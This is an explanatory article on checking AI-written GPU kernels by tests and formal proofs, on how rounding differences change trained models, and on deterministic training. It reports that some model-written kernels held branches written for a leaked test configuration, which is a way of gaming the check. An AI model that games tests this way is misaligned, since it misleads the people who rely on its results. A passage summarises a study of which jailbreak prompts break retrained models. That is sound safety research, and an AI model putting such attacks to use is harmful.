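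The other two kernels gave wrong answers. One of them, written by Gemini, was 36.5 times faster on a cryptographic task but contained a wrong constant for a number system. The search missed the error because it never ran that part of the code. A loose tolerance was not the cause, since the task used whole numbers and the test accepted only bit-identical output.

Keeping the withheld configuration secret also mattered. Three task descriptions had revealed it by mistake, and some kernels contained a branch written just for it. When Gallego removed the information and repeated the search, those branches disappeared. He also notes that if only a few configurations are possible, as with standard sizes in cryptography, a model can list them all without being told.

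*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) adds several checks to the usual comparison of outputs. They test whether a kernel propagates infinite and undefined values instead of hiding them, returns the same answer every time, and works at a different input size, and whether it keeps running totals in 16 bits where the reference uses 32. In a public collection of kernels that had passed their makers' own tests, 39.5% had faults that would be unacceptable at any error tolerance. The checks also found a defect in a training kernel that the verifier's developers had written by hand.

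### Exact tests over a finite field

Testers allow a margin because computers round, so a test without rounding can require exact agreement. One way to avoid rounding is to use whole numbers modulo a prime. Modulo 101, only the remainder after division by 101 counts, so 100 + 2 = 1. Division also works, and dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 51 because 2 × 51 = 102 = 1. Numbers that follow these rules form a *finite field*. Sums in a finite field don't depend on the order of addition, so two kernels that add the same terms in different orders return exactly the same result.

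Mirage, an optimizer that searches for faster versions of GPU programs, tests its candidates this way. The test relies on the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, which applies to programs that compute polynomials, meaning that they only add, subtract and multiply. If two polynomials of degree at most d differ over a finite field F with |F| elements, then at a random point

probability that they agree ≤ d / |F|

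A test based on this lemma can easily catch the faulty matrix multiplication above, which the tolerance test described earlier would always miss. The faulty result differs from the correct one by the missing product a × b, a polynomial of degree 2, so the lemma limits the chance of missing the fault modulo 101 to 2/101, or 1.98%. The exact chance is 1.97%, because the product is 0 only if a or b is 0, which happens for 201 of the 10,201 possible pairs. Three independent tests would all miss the fault at most once in about 129,000 attempts. With a prime near 2 billion, a single test would miss it about once in a billion attempts.

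A test modulo a prime misses any error that is a multiple of that prime. For example, a kernel that multiplied an output by 102 instead of 1 would pass every test modulo 101. Testers can make such misses very unlikely by using a larger prime or several primes.

Exponentials are harder because a finite field has no number e. Mirage gets around this with two related primes. As a small example, the powers of 2 modulo 7 are

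1, 2, 4, 1, 2, 4, …

The powers of 2 modulo 7 repeat every three steps, so a tester can keep the inputs modulo 3 and the exponentials modulo 7, and compute 2ˣ where the program has eˣ. This preserves the rule eˣ⁺ʸ = eˣ × eʸ, which attention kernels depend on. The result of an exponential is a number modulo 7 and can't be used as an exponent, because exponents have to be modulo 3, so the method allows only one exponential on any path from an input to an output.

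Numbers in a finite field also have no meaningful order from smaller to larger. Modulo 101, for example, adding 1 to 100 gives 0, so there is no meaningful way to pick the largest of several numbers. The test therefore can't handle ReLU or the step in safe softmax that subtracts the largest score. It also runs the kernel's formula on finite-field numbers instead of running its floating-point code, so a kernel can pass and still overflow or lose precision on a chip.

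### Checking every possible input

Biberstein and colleagues found the GELU bug by sampling outputs instead of inputs. A normal test computes all the outputs for a few inputs, while their system, DIRIGO, picks a few outputs and derives a formula for each in terms of the inputs, once for the original program and once for the new kernel. An automatic solver then looks for an input on which the two formulas differ. For the GELU kernel, one formula depends on a full column and the other on only half a column, so values that make them differ are easy to find.

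This works because a programming mistake such as a wrong loop limit usually spoils many outputs, even if it shows up only for rare inputs. Biberstein and colleagues applied DIRIGO to 6,988 AI-written kernels that had passed KernelBench's test. It found bugs in 600 of them (8.6%), nearly all within two minutes, and showed that another 1,646 were correct at every output. The 8.6% isn't directly comparable to the 39.5% reported for the stricter checks above, because DIRIGO keeps the size of the inputs fixed and treats numbers as exact, so it doesn't count kernels that mishandle undefined values or fail at another size.

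*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) presents Volta, a tool for proving that two kernels are equivalent. No program can decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent, but fast machine-learning kernels are regular enough that Volta can often decide whether two of them are. It reads PTX, the lowest-level language that NVIDIA documents for its GPUs, and needs no information about how the code was produced. Driscoll and colleagues used it on kernels produced by people, language models and compilers.

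They illustrate the method with two versions of softmax, the plain formula and the online version. Four threads work on four scores, x₀ to x₃. In the plain version, each thread computes the exponential of its own score and writes it into memory that all four share. The threads wait at a *barrier*, a point that none may pass until all have reached it. Each thread then adds up the four exponentials and divides its own by the total.

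Volta runs this program with symbols instead of numbers, a technique known as symbolic execution. The first thread's output is the expression

y₀ = e^x₀ / (((e^x₀ + e^x₁) + e^x₂) + e^x₃)

The online version keeps track of the largest score so far. With M₁ for the larger of x₀ and x₁, M₂ for the largest of the first three scores and M₃ for the largest of all four, the same output becomes

y₀ = e^(x₀ − M₃) / D

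D = ((e^(x₀ − M₁) + e^(x₁ − M₁)) × e^(M₁ − M₂) + e^(x₂ − M₂)) × e^(M₂ − M₃) + e^(x₃ − M₃)

Before comparing the two expressions, Volta has to account for the fact that a GPU may run its threads in any order. In the plain version, each of the four threads has six instructions left after the barrier, and there are about 2.3 trillion ways to interleave them. Volta tries only one of these, running the first thread until it reaches a barrier or finishes, then the second, and so on.

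A result called *confluence* justifies this. Driscoll and colleagues proved that every order leads to the same expressions, unless Volta reports a fault. The idea is that swapping two instructions from different threads doesn't change the result if neither writes to a location that the other uses. If one does, and no barrier separates them, the program has a *data race*, and its result may depend on which instruction runs first. Without the barrier in the plain softmax, for example, the first thread could read the second exponential before the second thread had written it. Volta records which thread has used each location since the last barrier, so it would report this race. It also reports deadlocks, in which threads wait for one another forever. The proof of confluence has many cases, so the team checked it with a proof assistant called Agda.

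What remains is a question of algebra. Two fractions are equal if multiplying each numerator by the other denominator gives the same result. In D, the exponents telescope. The first term, for instance, is

e^(x₀ − M₁) × e^(M₁ − M₂) × e^(M₂ − M₃) = e^(x₀ − M₃)

so D is just the sum of e^(xⱼ − M₃) over the four scores. Multiplying crosswise then gives the same four terms on both sides:

e^(2x₀ − M₃) + e^(x₀ + x₁ − M₃) + e^(x₀ + x₂ − M₃) + e^(x₀ + x₃ − M₃)

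Volta writes both sides in a standard form, sorts the terms and compares them.

This comparison would miss an equality if two different lists of terms always had the same value. Driscoll and colleagues proved that this can't happen when each term is a polynomial times e raised to a polynomial. With a single variable x, exponentials with different exponents grow at different rates. For example, e²ˣ eventually outgrows eˣ multiplied by any polynomial, so the smaller term can't cancel the larger one. The whole sum is therefore 0 everywhere only if every polynomial multiplying an exponential is 0. The team extended the argument to many variables with the same Schwartz–Zippel lemma that finite-field testing uses. The theorem doesn't cover maximums or exponentials inside other exponentials, which Volta simplifies with additional rules that may not always succeed.

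The method depends on several assumptions, most of which Volta checks before it accepts a kernel. The number of threads and the sizes of all arrays must be fixed in advance. The values in the arrays must not affect which instructions a thread runs or which memory addresses it uses. Multiplications, convolutions and attention usually meet these conditions. Sorting does not, because the next step depends on which number is larger, so Volta can't check the kernels that pick the best few experts in a mixture-of-experts model. It also can't handle square roots, which many normalization layers use.

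A GPU divides its threads into blocks, and Volta compares only the first block of each kernel, on the assumption that the others behave the same way. It would therefore miss a mistake that occurs only in the last, partly filled block.

Within these limits, Volta took less than three minutes to check each kernel that Driscoll and colleagues tried. One set came from a well-known NVIDIA tutorial that presents seven increasingly fast versions of a sum. Volta proved versions two to four equal to the first and rejected the last three because of data races. Those three relied on groups of 32 threads moving in step. NVIDIA's older chips ran threads that way, but newer ones don't guarantee it, so a test on an older chip would have found nothing wrong.

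Volta proves equality only over the real numbers, so it accepts the two softmax versions as equal even though the plain one overflows on large scores. It also can't distinguish a kernel that adds in 16 bits from one that adds in 32. Driscoll and colleagues chose this standard because they expect that a checker that accounted for rounding would reject many of the fastest kernels merely for changing the order of additions.

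### Proofs about 32-bit numbers

In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) try to prove equality for the 32-bit numbers the chip actually uses. They use Lean, a proof assistant in which people or AI systems write formal proofs and a small trusted program checks each step.

The system begins with a PyTorch program, which a fixed translator turns into a mathematical specification in Lean. A language model writes a kernel in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming language for GPUs, and a second translator turns the kernel into a Lean program whose instructions run one after another. An automatic solver then tries to prove that the specification and the Lean program return the same 32-bit result for every input. If the solver fails, the language model can write the missing proof steps, and Lean checks them. The system accepts only proofs that use no axioms beyond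 Lean's three standard ones, so the model can't add its own assumptions.

The Lean program is sequential, so this proof can't rule out data races. Another tool, VerCors, has to verify that the threads don't interfere with one another and that they access only the memory they are allowed to use. The language model annotates the kernel with what each thread reads and writes, and VerCors checks whether these annotations are correct.

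Exponentials cause difficulties here too. The standard for floating-point arithmetic fixes exactly how a chip must round a sum or a product but only recommends a rounding for exponentials, and Lean has no exact description of what NVIDIA's exponential function returns. Browne and colleagues therefore treat it as *opaque*, meaning that the proof uses the function without knowing anything about its values. With E for this unknown function, the specification and the kernel for the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, both compute

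1 / (1 + E(−x))

Both apply E to the same number and then perform the same addition and division, so they agree whatever E is. The sigmoid also equals eˣ / (1 + eˣ) over the reals, but the system would not accept this version as equivalent. Converting one form into the other requires the rule eˣ⁺ʸ = eˣ × eʸ, which fails for some inputs because of rounding. The online softmax depends on the same rule, so this method couldn't prove it equal to the safe version either.

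Treating functions as opaque can still expose a real difference. In a kernel for another activation function, the weaker of the two language models replaced the normal exponential with a faster, approximate one. The system treated the two as different unknown functions, so the proof failed and the model switched back to the normal exponential.

In another case, the proof exposed a difference that a tolerance test could never detect. Claude Opus 5 wrote a ReLU that returned 0 if its input was less than 0 and otherwise returned the input. This is correct for real numbers, but floating-point formats have both a positive and a negative zero, which compare as equal. Negative zero is therefore not less than zero, so the kernel returned it unchanged, whereas the specification returns positive zero. The two results differ in a single bit, which would do no harm in most networks, but dividing 1 by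 negative zero gives minus infinity instead of plus infinity.

Opus 5 next wrote a version that returned 0 for every input less than or equal to 0. It agreed with the specification on all inputs, but the system also rejected it because the solver couldn't find a proof. A rejection therefore doesn't prove that a kernel is wrong.

A similar discrepancy in softmax, involving NaN ("not a number"), is more worrying. NaN is the error value that a chip returns when a calculation fails. Under the specification, the largest score comes out as NaN if any score is NaN. The library function that the weaker model used for this step ignores NaN and returns the other number. Engineers rely on NaN to detect failures during training, so a kernel that removes it can hide them. The model kept using the function and failed in all five attempts.

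The experiment covered 30 KernelBench problems, and each model had up to five valid attempts per problem. Opus 5 proved equivalence on all 30, and on 22 of them a single kernel passed both the equivalence proof and the safety check. The other model, which Browne and colleagues call GPT-5.6 Terra in the text and GPT-5-fast in the tables, proved equivalence on 18 and had a single kernel pass both checks on 11. VerCors accepted kernels for 23 problems from each model, and most of its rejections were on matrix multiplications. Some of the rejected kernels were safe, including one where the model only had to add a note about the size of the memory, without changing the computation. Each model went through the set only once, so the results give little indication of how much they would vary between runs.

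This method is strict enough to rule out many fast kernels. For a matrix multiplication, the specification includes the order of the additions, so a kernel that adds in a different order can't pass. Browne and colleagues say they weren't trying to write fast kernels. Their method suits cases where the kernel keeps the original order or where engineers write the faster order into the specification.

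### Proofs for larger kernels

In *LARK*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) also have language models write proofs for Lean to check, but they return to exact arithmetic and work with faster code. One example is a matrix multiplication kernel written in about 300 lines of PTX. It copies small pieces of the two matrices into shared memory, multiplies them, and then overwrites them with the next pieces. If the barrier between these steps is missing, one thread may overwrite numbers that another is still reading. A kernel with this bug can pass every test if the threads on a particular GPU happen to finish reading in time.

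LARK requires three proofs for each kernel:

1. Between one barrier and the next, no thread writes to a location that another thread reads or writes.
2. A shorter description of the kernel, which a language model writes using loops and larger steps, does exactly what the full list of instructions does.
3. This shorter description produces the same output as the PyTorch program.

The first proof would fail for the kernel with the missing barrier. The second makes the third manageable by letting the model work from a shorter description of the kernel. In that description, a loop that runs 16 times becomes one step repeated 16 times, and the model can prove by induction that each repetition adds the right amount. A mistake in the description can't lead to a false theorem, because the second proof would fail.

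On a benchmark called KernelCraft, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 proved 10 of 12 single-operation kernels correct in PTX, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all five of the more complex ones, including an attention kernel. Opus 5.5 read an average of 107 million tokens per kernel, while Volta took three minutes of ordinary computation, though the two systems were not tested on the same kernels. All the failed proofs for single-operation kernels ran out of time or money, and none showed that a kernel was wrong.

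To test whether LARK rejects incorrect kernels, Zhang, Nie and colleagues introduced 42 small errors, such as a changed sign or a missing barrier, into kernels it had already verified. LARK rejected all 42. This is expected, because LARK rejects any kernel it can't verify, and a system that rejected every kernel would do equally well. The result is informative only alongside the number of correct kernels that LARK accepts.

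The team also tested LARK on ten kernels from widely used open-source projects. LARK verified nine after small rewrites, some of which changed the meaning slightly, for instance by treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one. The theorems apply to the rewritten versions. LARK rejected the tenth, a softmax kernel in which one thread reads a neighboring output while another thread may be writing it. The first thread discards the value it reads, so the race never affects the result and no comparison of outputs could detect it. LARK rejects harmless races like this one as well as harmful ones.

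### What the proofs take for granted

A proof about a kernel applies to a mathematical model of the kernel. Anyone relying on the proof has to trust that the model matches the real program and chip, and that any part of the argument not checked by a proof assistant is correct.

| Proof | Sense of "same" | What its users still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Volta | Equality over the reals | Volta's own code; the parts of the theory that Agda has not checked; the assumption that the first block represents all the others |
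| Lean and VerCors, as used by Browne and colleagues | Bitwise equality in 32 bits | The translation from parallel CUDA code to a sequential Lean program; the automatic solvers; the assumption that PyTorch and the kernel use the same exponential function |
| LARK | Equality over the reals | The models of the GPU and of the PyTorch program; a known theorem about reordering race-free threads, which the team did not prove in Lean; the description of the inputs and outputs; the assumption that the kernel stays within its memory |

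These systems still use tests. Zhang, Nie and colleagues tested their definition of each GPU instruction against a real GPU on random numbers before using it in a proof. Their proofs don't cover rounding or overflow, so they check those with an ordinary tolerance test and report its margin next to the theorem.

All three methods also assume that the compiler, the software that translates the kernel into the chip's own instructions, works correctly. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a fault in the compiler for Google's TPUs, one of the faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. To choose the next token, the system first had to find the tokens with the highest probabilities, which it did with a fast approximate routine. The compiler fault sometimes made this routine return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch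 sizes and model configurations.

An earlier workaround had hidden the fault until late August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had solved the underlying problem. The error was hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before and after the routine, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. A test of the routine by itself could easily have passed, and a correct proof about its source code would not have revealed the error. Anthropic's regular evaluations also missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token. The company replaced the approximate routine with an exact one, even though it was slightly slower.

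## What does a rounding difference do to the trained model?

A rounding difference in the first training step usually produces a different model. The new model is normally about as good as the old one on average, but its weights and many of its individual answers differ almost as much as if the run had started from another seed. A few kinds of rounding error are harmful, either because the errors all go in the same direction or because they create a mismatch between two parts of a computation that have to agree.

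### From one step to a whole run

If a new implementation, G, always returns the same bits as the original step function, F, then by induction the two runs agree after every step and end with the same model.

The argument is much weaker if G only comes close to F. Let e be the most by which G can differ from F in a single step, and let L be the largest factor by which F can stretch the distance between two states. If the old run is in state s and the new run in state r, at distance d(t) from each other, then after the next step

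d(t+1) = |G(r) − F(s)| ≤ |G(r) − F(r)| + |F(r) − F(s)| ≤ e + L·d(t)

The distance starts at 0, so it is at most e after one step and e + Le after two. After T steps,

d(T) ≤ e(1 + L + … + L^(T−1)) = e(L^T − 1)/(L − 1)

The bound on the distance between the two models is very sensitive to L. If L is 0.999, the distance never exceeds 1,000e, however long the run. If L is 1.001, the bound after 80,957 steps, a realistic length for a language model's training run, is about 10³⁸e. That is too large to rule out any model that anyone could train.

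The bound allows the runs to move far apart but doesn't predict that they will. It assumes that every step stretches the distance by the maximum factor and that every new error adds to the earlier ones, which may not happen in real runs. A model with a single weight w and the loss (w² − 1)²/4 shows how much the bound can overestimate the distance. The loss is lowest at w = 1 and w = −1, with a local maximum at 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step near 0 multiplies w by about 1.1, so runs that start at 0.000001 and −0.000001 move apart exponentially. Within 200 steps they are close to 1 and −1, and further steps bring them closer to those values. The distance between them therefore stays at about 2, but after 1,000 steps the worst-case bound with L = 1.1 is more than 10³⁵. Both runs also reach a loss of 0, so someone watching only the loss would not see that their weights differ.

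### One changed weight

Real image classifiers have behaved a little like this example. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, with every source of randomness fixed. They then trained it again after changing one weight in the first layer by a single bit, or around 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. After three passes through the data, one network classified 41.27% of the test images correctly and the other 30.85%. By the end of training, the accuracies were 90.0% and 90.12%.

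Summers and Dinneen also varied one source of randomness at a time. When only the behavior of cuDNN, NVIDIA's low-level library, varied between runs, two networks disagreed on an average of 10.5% of the test images, compared with 10.7% when only the starting weights varied. In one operation they tested, cuDNN's nondeterminism had changed the output by just 0.003%.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, multiplied one starting weight by 1.001. After 128 passes through the data, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. Computing only the first training step in a different number format had a similar effect. In short runs, changing the one weight caused less disagreement than changing the seed (7.0–7.5% against about 8.5%), so the difference takes some time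 to develop.

Two networks can disagree on single images without either being better overall. Jordan trained 60,000 networks with different seeds and split the test images into two halves. The quarter of the networks that did best on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second, so their lead was almost entirely luck. Real differences were larger on unfamiliar kinds of images. Jordan estimated that accuracy among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, had a true standard deviation of 0.034 points on new images of the same kind and 0.257 points on sketches. If a rounding difference acts like a new seed, an ordinary test set will show almost no effect even when the two models differ measurably on other kinds of images.

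The timing of the difference also matters. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, and added a small disturbance to the copy. They then trained both deterministically on identical batches, so only the disturbance could make the final networks differ. They measured the distance between the final weights and also the *loss barrier*, which is how far the loss rises along a straight line from one set of weights to the other. In the one-weight example, the barrier is 0.25, the height of the ridge at 0. A barrier near zero suggests that both networks ended in the same valley.

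For a randomly initialized image classifier, disturbing one weight at the start was enough to produce a large barrier. The same disturbance had much less effect after 0.5% of training, and halfway through training only disturbances of about 10% of the starting weights' scale produced any barrier. Reordering the units of one network to match the other did not lower the barriers, so the networks had probably learned different functions rather than the same function with its units reordered. Using a wider, shallower network and raising the learning rate more slowly both made training more stable, but even together they did not remove the initial sensitivity.

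Kwok and colleagues also found that neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially over training, although the worst-case bound allows it. They did not establish what determines the growth.

Networks that had already been trained were orders of magnitude more stable, so changing a kernel before fine-tuning should have less effect. But more pre-training did not always help. On two language tasks, BERT models (an older type of language model) were most sensitive when fine-tuning started from the last pre-training checkpoint. A 1-billion-weight OLMo model also became less stable with longer pre-training.

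Summers and Dinneen found almost as much variation in accuracy when they kept training deterministic for the first 50 of 500 passes. This is compatible with the result above because the experiments measured different things. Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue after that until the end of training, and two networks in the same valley can still answer individual questions differently. Replacing a kernel is closer to their case, since the new kernel rounds differently at every step, not just once.

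### Training a language model twice

Measuring the effect in language models requires several complete pre-training runs, which few groups can afford. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers 50 runs, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each seed determined the starting weights and which examples went into each batch. The runs show how much results vary when only the seed changes, called the *seed spread*, but they don't isolate the effect of rounding.

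Average accuracy was mostly stable across seeds, but models trained with different seeds agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers. Their Cohen's kappa was about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On questions with four equally common answers, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. Two of the ten largest models were clear outliers, with sudden spikes in training loss and worse final scores, so the spread across seeds can include runs that go wrong.

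Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of rounding from that of the seed in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises a harmful request to get past a model's training to refuse. They used 75 published 1-billion-weight models, three seeds for each of 25 training datasets. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy. They collected 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from each of the 150 resulting models and calculated how often each prompt worked on each model. For any two models, the correlation between these rates, corrected for sampling noise, measures how consistently the same prompts break both.

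Models from the same pre-training run had an average correlation of 0.984. Changing the pre-training seed reduced this to 0.811, and also changing the dataset reduced it only slightly further, to 0.779.

To find out how much of the drop came from the seed itself, Chang and colleagues repeated one of the pre-training runs twice. Both reruns began with exactly the same weights as the original and used the same data in the same order. The reruns also used the same software and the same type of GPU as each other, so only GPU nondeterminism, such as a varying order of additions, could separate them. These are the correlations for the dataset in question:

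| What the two models have in common | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pre-training run | 0.985 |
| The same seed, software and type of GPU, but separate runs | 0.851 |
| The same seed, but different software and GPUs | 0.839 and 0.842 |
| The same dataset, but different seeds | 0.814 |

Nondeterminism alone therefore caused a drop almost four-fifths as large as a new seed did. On harmless prompts, which some models also refuse, the two reruns were no more alike than models with different seeds. The experiment covers only one seed of one small model, and the reported uncertainty accounts for the choice of prompts but not for variation between runs, so the fraction could easily differ for other seeds or models.

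Chang and colleagues trained three more copies for 100 steps and found that nearly all the weight matrices and vectors already differed after the first step, by 2.5 millionths of the weights' overall size. By step 100 the difference had grown 8,000-fold, to about 2%, an average of roughly 9.5% per step. Growth then slowed. Over the remaining 69,000 or so steps of the full reruns, the difference grew only about 66-fold, to 1.32 times the weights' overall size. Two models with different seeds ended 1.42 apart on the same measure, about what one would expect of two unrelated lists of numbers of the same overall size (the square root of 2, or 1.41).

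After step 10,000, the loss of both reruns on held-out text stayed within 0.011 of the average for the three published runs, which themselves differed from that average by up to 0.008. In this case, a rounding difference left the model's general ability almost unchanged but changed which attacks work against it. Developers may therefore have to restart safety testing after retraining. The most effective of 91 attack templates remained the most effective after a new pre-training seed in only 27% of pairs, compared with 67% when only the order of examples in safety training changed. A developer who switches to a faster kernel and pre-trains the model again should expect similar changes in which attacks work, even if the kernel is correct.

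These results also make it hard to check an implementation by comparing whole runs. Before the main experiment, Chang and colleagues tried to reproduce a 150-million-weight model. They had decided in advance that its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, should stay within 1% of the original's on each of eleven sets of text. The difference was up to 4.7% during training and 2.0% at the end. They then started a second run with identical code and settings, and at one point early in training it differed from their first run by 15.6% on one set, so the 1% limit would have rejected even an unchanged program. Comparing single steps from the same state avoids this problem because the differences have no time to grow.

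Post-training was far less sensitive to rounding differences. Partway through the project, the team changed how the first stage of safety training divided its work among GPUs, and trained 12 models both ways. The correlation between the two versions of a model was 0.9999, so the same prompts broke both. The distance between their weights averaged 9, compared with about 34 for models that saw the examples in a different order. This directly tests a change in implementation, and the result agrees with Kwok and colleagues' finding that trained networks are much more stable than new ones.

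### Errors that go in one direction

If a new kernel only has the effect of a new seed, there seems little reason to object to it, since nobody chose the old seed for its merits. Either kernel could lead to an unlucky run. This argument is good, and the experiments above support it, as long as the rounding errors are as likely to be positive as negative and are unrelated to one another.

Some rounding errors are biased, however, and changing the seed does not remove them. Suppose each of 10,000 steps adds an error of magnitude 0.001 to some quantity. If the signs are random, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically around 0.1, because it grows with the square root of the number of steps. If all the errors have the same sign, the total is 10.

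Rounding can stop a weight from changing during training. Just above 1, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0078 apart. If a program stores a weight of 1 in this format and the optimizer adds 0.001, the result rounds back to 1. A thousand such updates would leave the weight at 1 instead of raising it to 2. Training programs commonly keep a 32-bit copy of the weights for this reason.

*Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) traces a collapse in training to a less obvious bias in flash attention, a widely used fast attention kernel. The kernel multiplies attention weights by the vectors they apply to, adds up the products and rounds the totals to bfloat16. Between −4 and −8, this format has a number every 0.03125, including −4.6875 and −4.71875. The following sums (with numbers chosen here for illustration) show how the bias can arise:

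−2.34375 − 2.34375 − 0.001 = −4.6885, which rounds to −4.6875

−2.34375 − 2.359375 − 0.001 = −4.704125, which rounds to −4.71875

In the first sum, the two large terms add up to a number that bfloat16 can represent, and rounding drops the small third term, for an error of +0.001. In the second, the large terms add up to a value exactly halfway between two bfloat16 numbers, and the small term makes the total round to the more negative one, for an error of about −0.015. Even if both cases are equally common, the average error is negative. According to the analysis, such errors accumulate over many additions and eventually destabilize training. The proposed fix is a modified kernel that removes the rounding bias.

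The usual checks on a kernel would probably miss this fault. The kernel is mathematically equal to ordinary attention, so a proof in exact arithmetic would not reveal it. The error in the second sum is 0.3% of the result, well within the 1.6% that PyTorch's comparison function allows for bfloat16. A better test would compare the outputs with a 32-bit reference and average the signed differences. Unbiased errors would mostly cancel, leaving any bias. The test inputs would have to resemble those of real training, since the bias depends on which numbers the kernel adds.

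### Two engines for one model

In reinforcement learning, rounding can cause problems even when neither kernel is biased. Training programs for language models usually use one software engine to generate answers as fast as possible and a separate one to recompute their probabilities and calculate gradients from them. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting mismatch, in which both engines load the same weights but assign different probabilities to the same token.

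*Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) divides the causes into three groups: number formats and where the program converts between them, different kernels, and different orders of addition. Some generation engines also save time by using much lower precision, which widens the gap.

The difference matters because the usual gradient formula is meant for answers generated by the model being trained. Suppose the training engine gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the generation engine gives it 0.52. The token then appears 4% more often than it should, so the update gives it 4% too much weight. *FP8-RL* (2026) explains that the model is in effect learning from the answers of a slightly different model, which can make training unstable or cause it to collapse.

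A kernel that speeds up only the generation engine or only the training engine can widen the gap between them. The training method requires the two engines to agree with each other, so a change to the generation engine that seems to preserve behavior can alter what the model learns, even if each engine passes its own tolerance test. A new seed doesn't have this effect, because it changes the starting point for both engines and they still agree as well as before.

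Importance sampling is a common correction. If p is the probability of a token x in the training engine and q its probability in the generation engine, the program multiplies the token's contribution to the gradient, g, by p/q. On average this restores the intended result:

Σ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · g(x) = Σ p(x) · g(x)

In the example, the weight is 0.50/0.52, or about 0.96, which exactly offsets the extra 4%. But this corrects only the choice of one token, and the text before that token also came from the generation engine. Correcting for a whole answer means multiplying the ratios of all its tokens. If each token in a 1,000-token answer has a ratio of 0.999, the product is 0.37. These products vary greatly between answers and make the gradient noisy, so programs often cap the weights or discard tokens with extreme ones. This makes training steadier but brings back some of the error.

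Mixture-of-experts models need a further correction because they send each token to a few of many subnetworks, and a tiny numerical difference can change which ones they select. The generation and training engines may then run different subnetworks for the same token. One remedy is to record the selections during generation and reuse them in training.

Other remedies reduce the discrepancy itself. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) argues that bfloat16 is the main cause. FP16, an older 16-bit format, covers a narrower range of numbers but has 11 significant binary digits instead of 8, so its rounding is eight times finer. Using it in both engines reportedly almost eliminates the mismatch. Engineers can also make both engines return the same bits, as Zhang, Ding and colleagues did by fixing the order of additions, though this slows computation somewhat.

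Some gaps between the engines come from outdated weights rather than rounding. To avoid waiting, many systems let the generation engine continue with slightly old weights while the training engine updates its own. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this lag separately from the numerical causes because it grows with the size of the updates. Engineers can reduce it by sending new weights to the generation engine more often, but not by improving precision. An engineer testing a faster generation kernel should therefore give both engines the same weights first, then compare the new kernel's probabilities with those of both the training engine and the old kernel.

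## Can a whole training run be repeated bit for bit?

A developer can repeat a whole training run bit for bit if every operation rounds the same way each time and every random choice comes out the same. On one type of machine, this is now possible with very little slowdown. Getting the same bits from different kinds of chip is harder, and made training five to seven times slower than normal for Open-1B, a language model that the company Gensyn trained this way in 2026.

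### Determinism, batch invariance and bitwise reproducibility

*Determinism* means that the same program on the same machine returns the same bits each time. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from *bitwise reproducibility*, which also requires the same bits on different kinds of hardware, such as an NVIDIA GPU and a CPU. A program can be deterministic on each of two machines and still return different bits on one than on the other.

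*Batch invariance* means that the result for one item doesn't depend on what else the chip processes with it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) shows how this differs from determinism. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same bits every time, but sending one prompt to a language model 1,000 times with greedy decoding gave 80 different answers. The server groups each request with others that arrive at about the same time, and the size of the group affects how the kernels split their sums.

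*God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) includes the code of an AI-written attention kernel that uses the batch size to decide how many pieces to split a request into. The kernel cuts a request that fills 200 pages of memory into 64 pieces if it runs alone, but into 17 if three requests of the same length run with it. Each piece has its own partial sum, so the order of addition changes. Of 83 published AI-written kernels to which batch invariance applies, 19 lacked it. When Bao and colleagues added checks for it to three systems that write kernels, the share of kernels that passed rose from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the kernels kept 91.8% of their average speedup.

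### Sources of difference and their remedies

Differences between runs most often come from the order of summation, and the usual remedy is to keep that order the same. This also requires using the same kernels in every run. Many programs time several versions of a kernel and keep the fastest, so a small delay during the timing can make a program choose a different version, which changes the arithmetic of the whole run.

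Atomic additions let many threads add to the same memory location, one at a time, in whatever order they arrive, so the order of addition is unpredictable even within one kernel. Attention kernels often use them in the backward pass. Engineers can instead give each group of threads its own memory and add up the partial sums in a fixed order at the end, but threads may then have to wait for one another. *DASH* (2026) reduces the waiting by rescheduling the work, which makes the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times faster.

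Another remedy is to make the sum exact, so that the order of addition doesn't matter. Open-1B does this for one of its attention gradients by adding the values as 64-bit integer multiples of a tiny unit, which give the same total in any order. *FoldAttention* (2026) also uses a sum that doesn't depend on order. It reports that two widely used attention kernels take 24% and 19% longer in their deterministic modes than in their normal modes. With its own kernel, the time for a whole training step is within 0.5% of the time for a nondeterministic step. Three runs of 2,000 steps with this kernel ended with identical weights.

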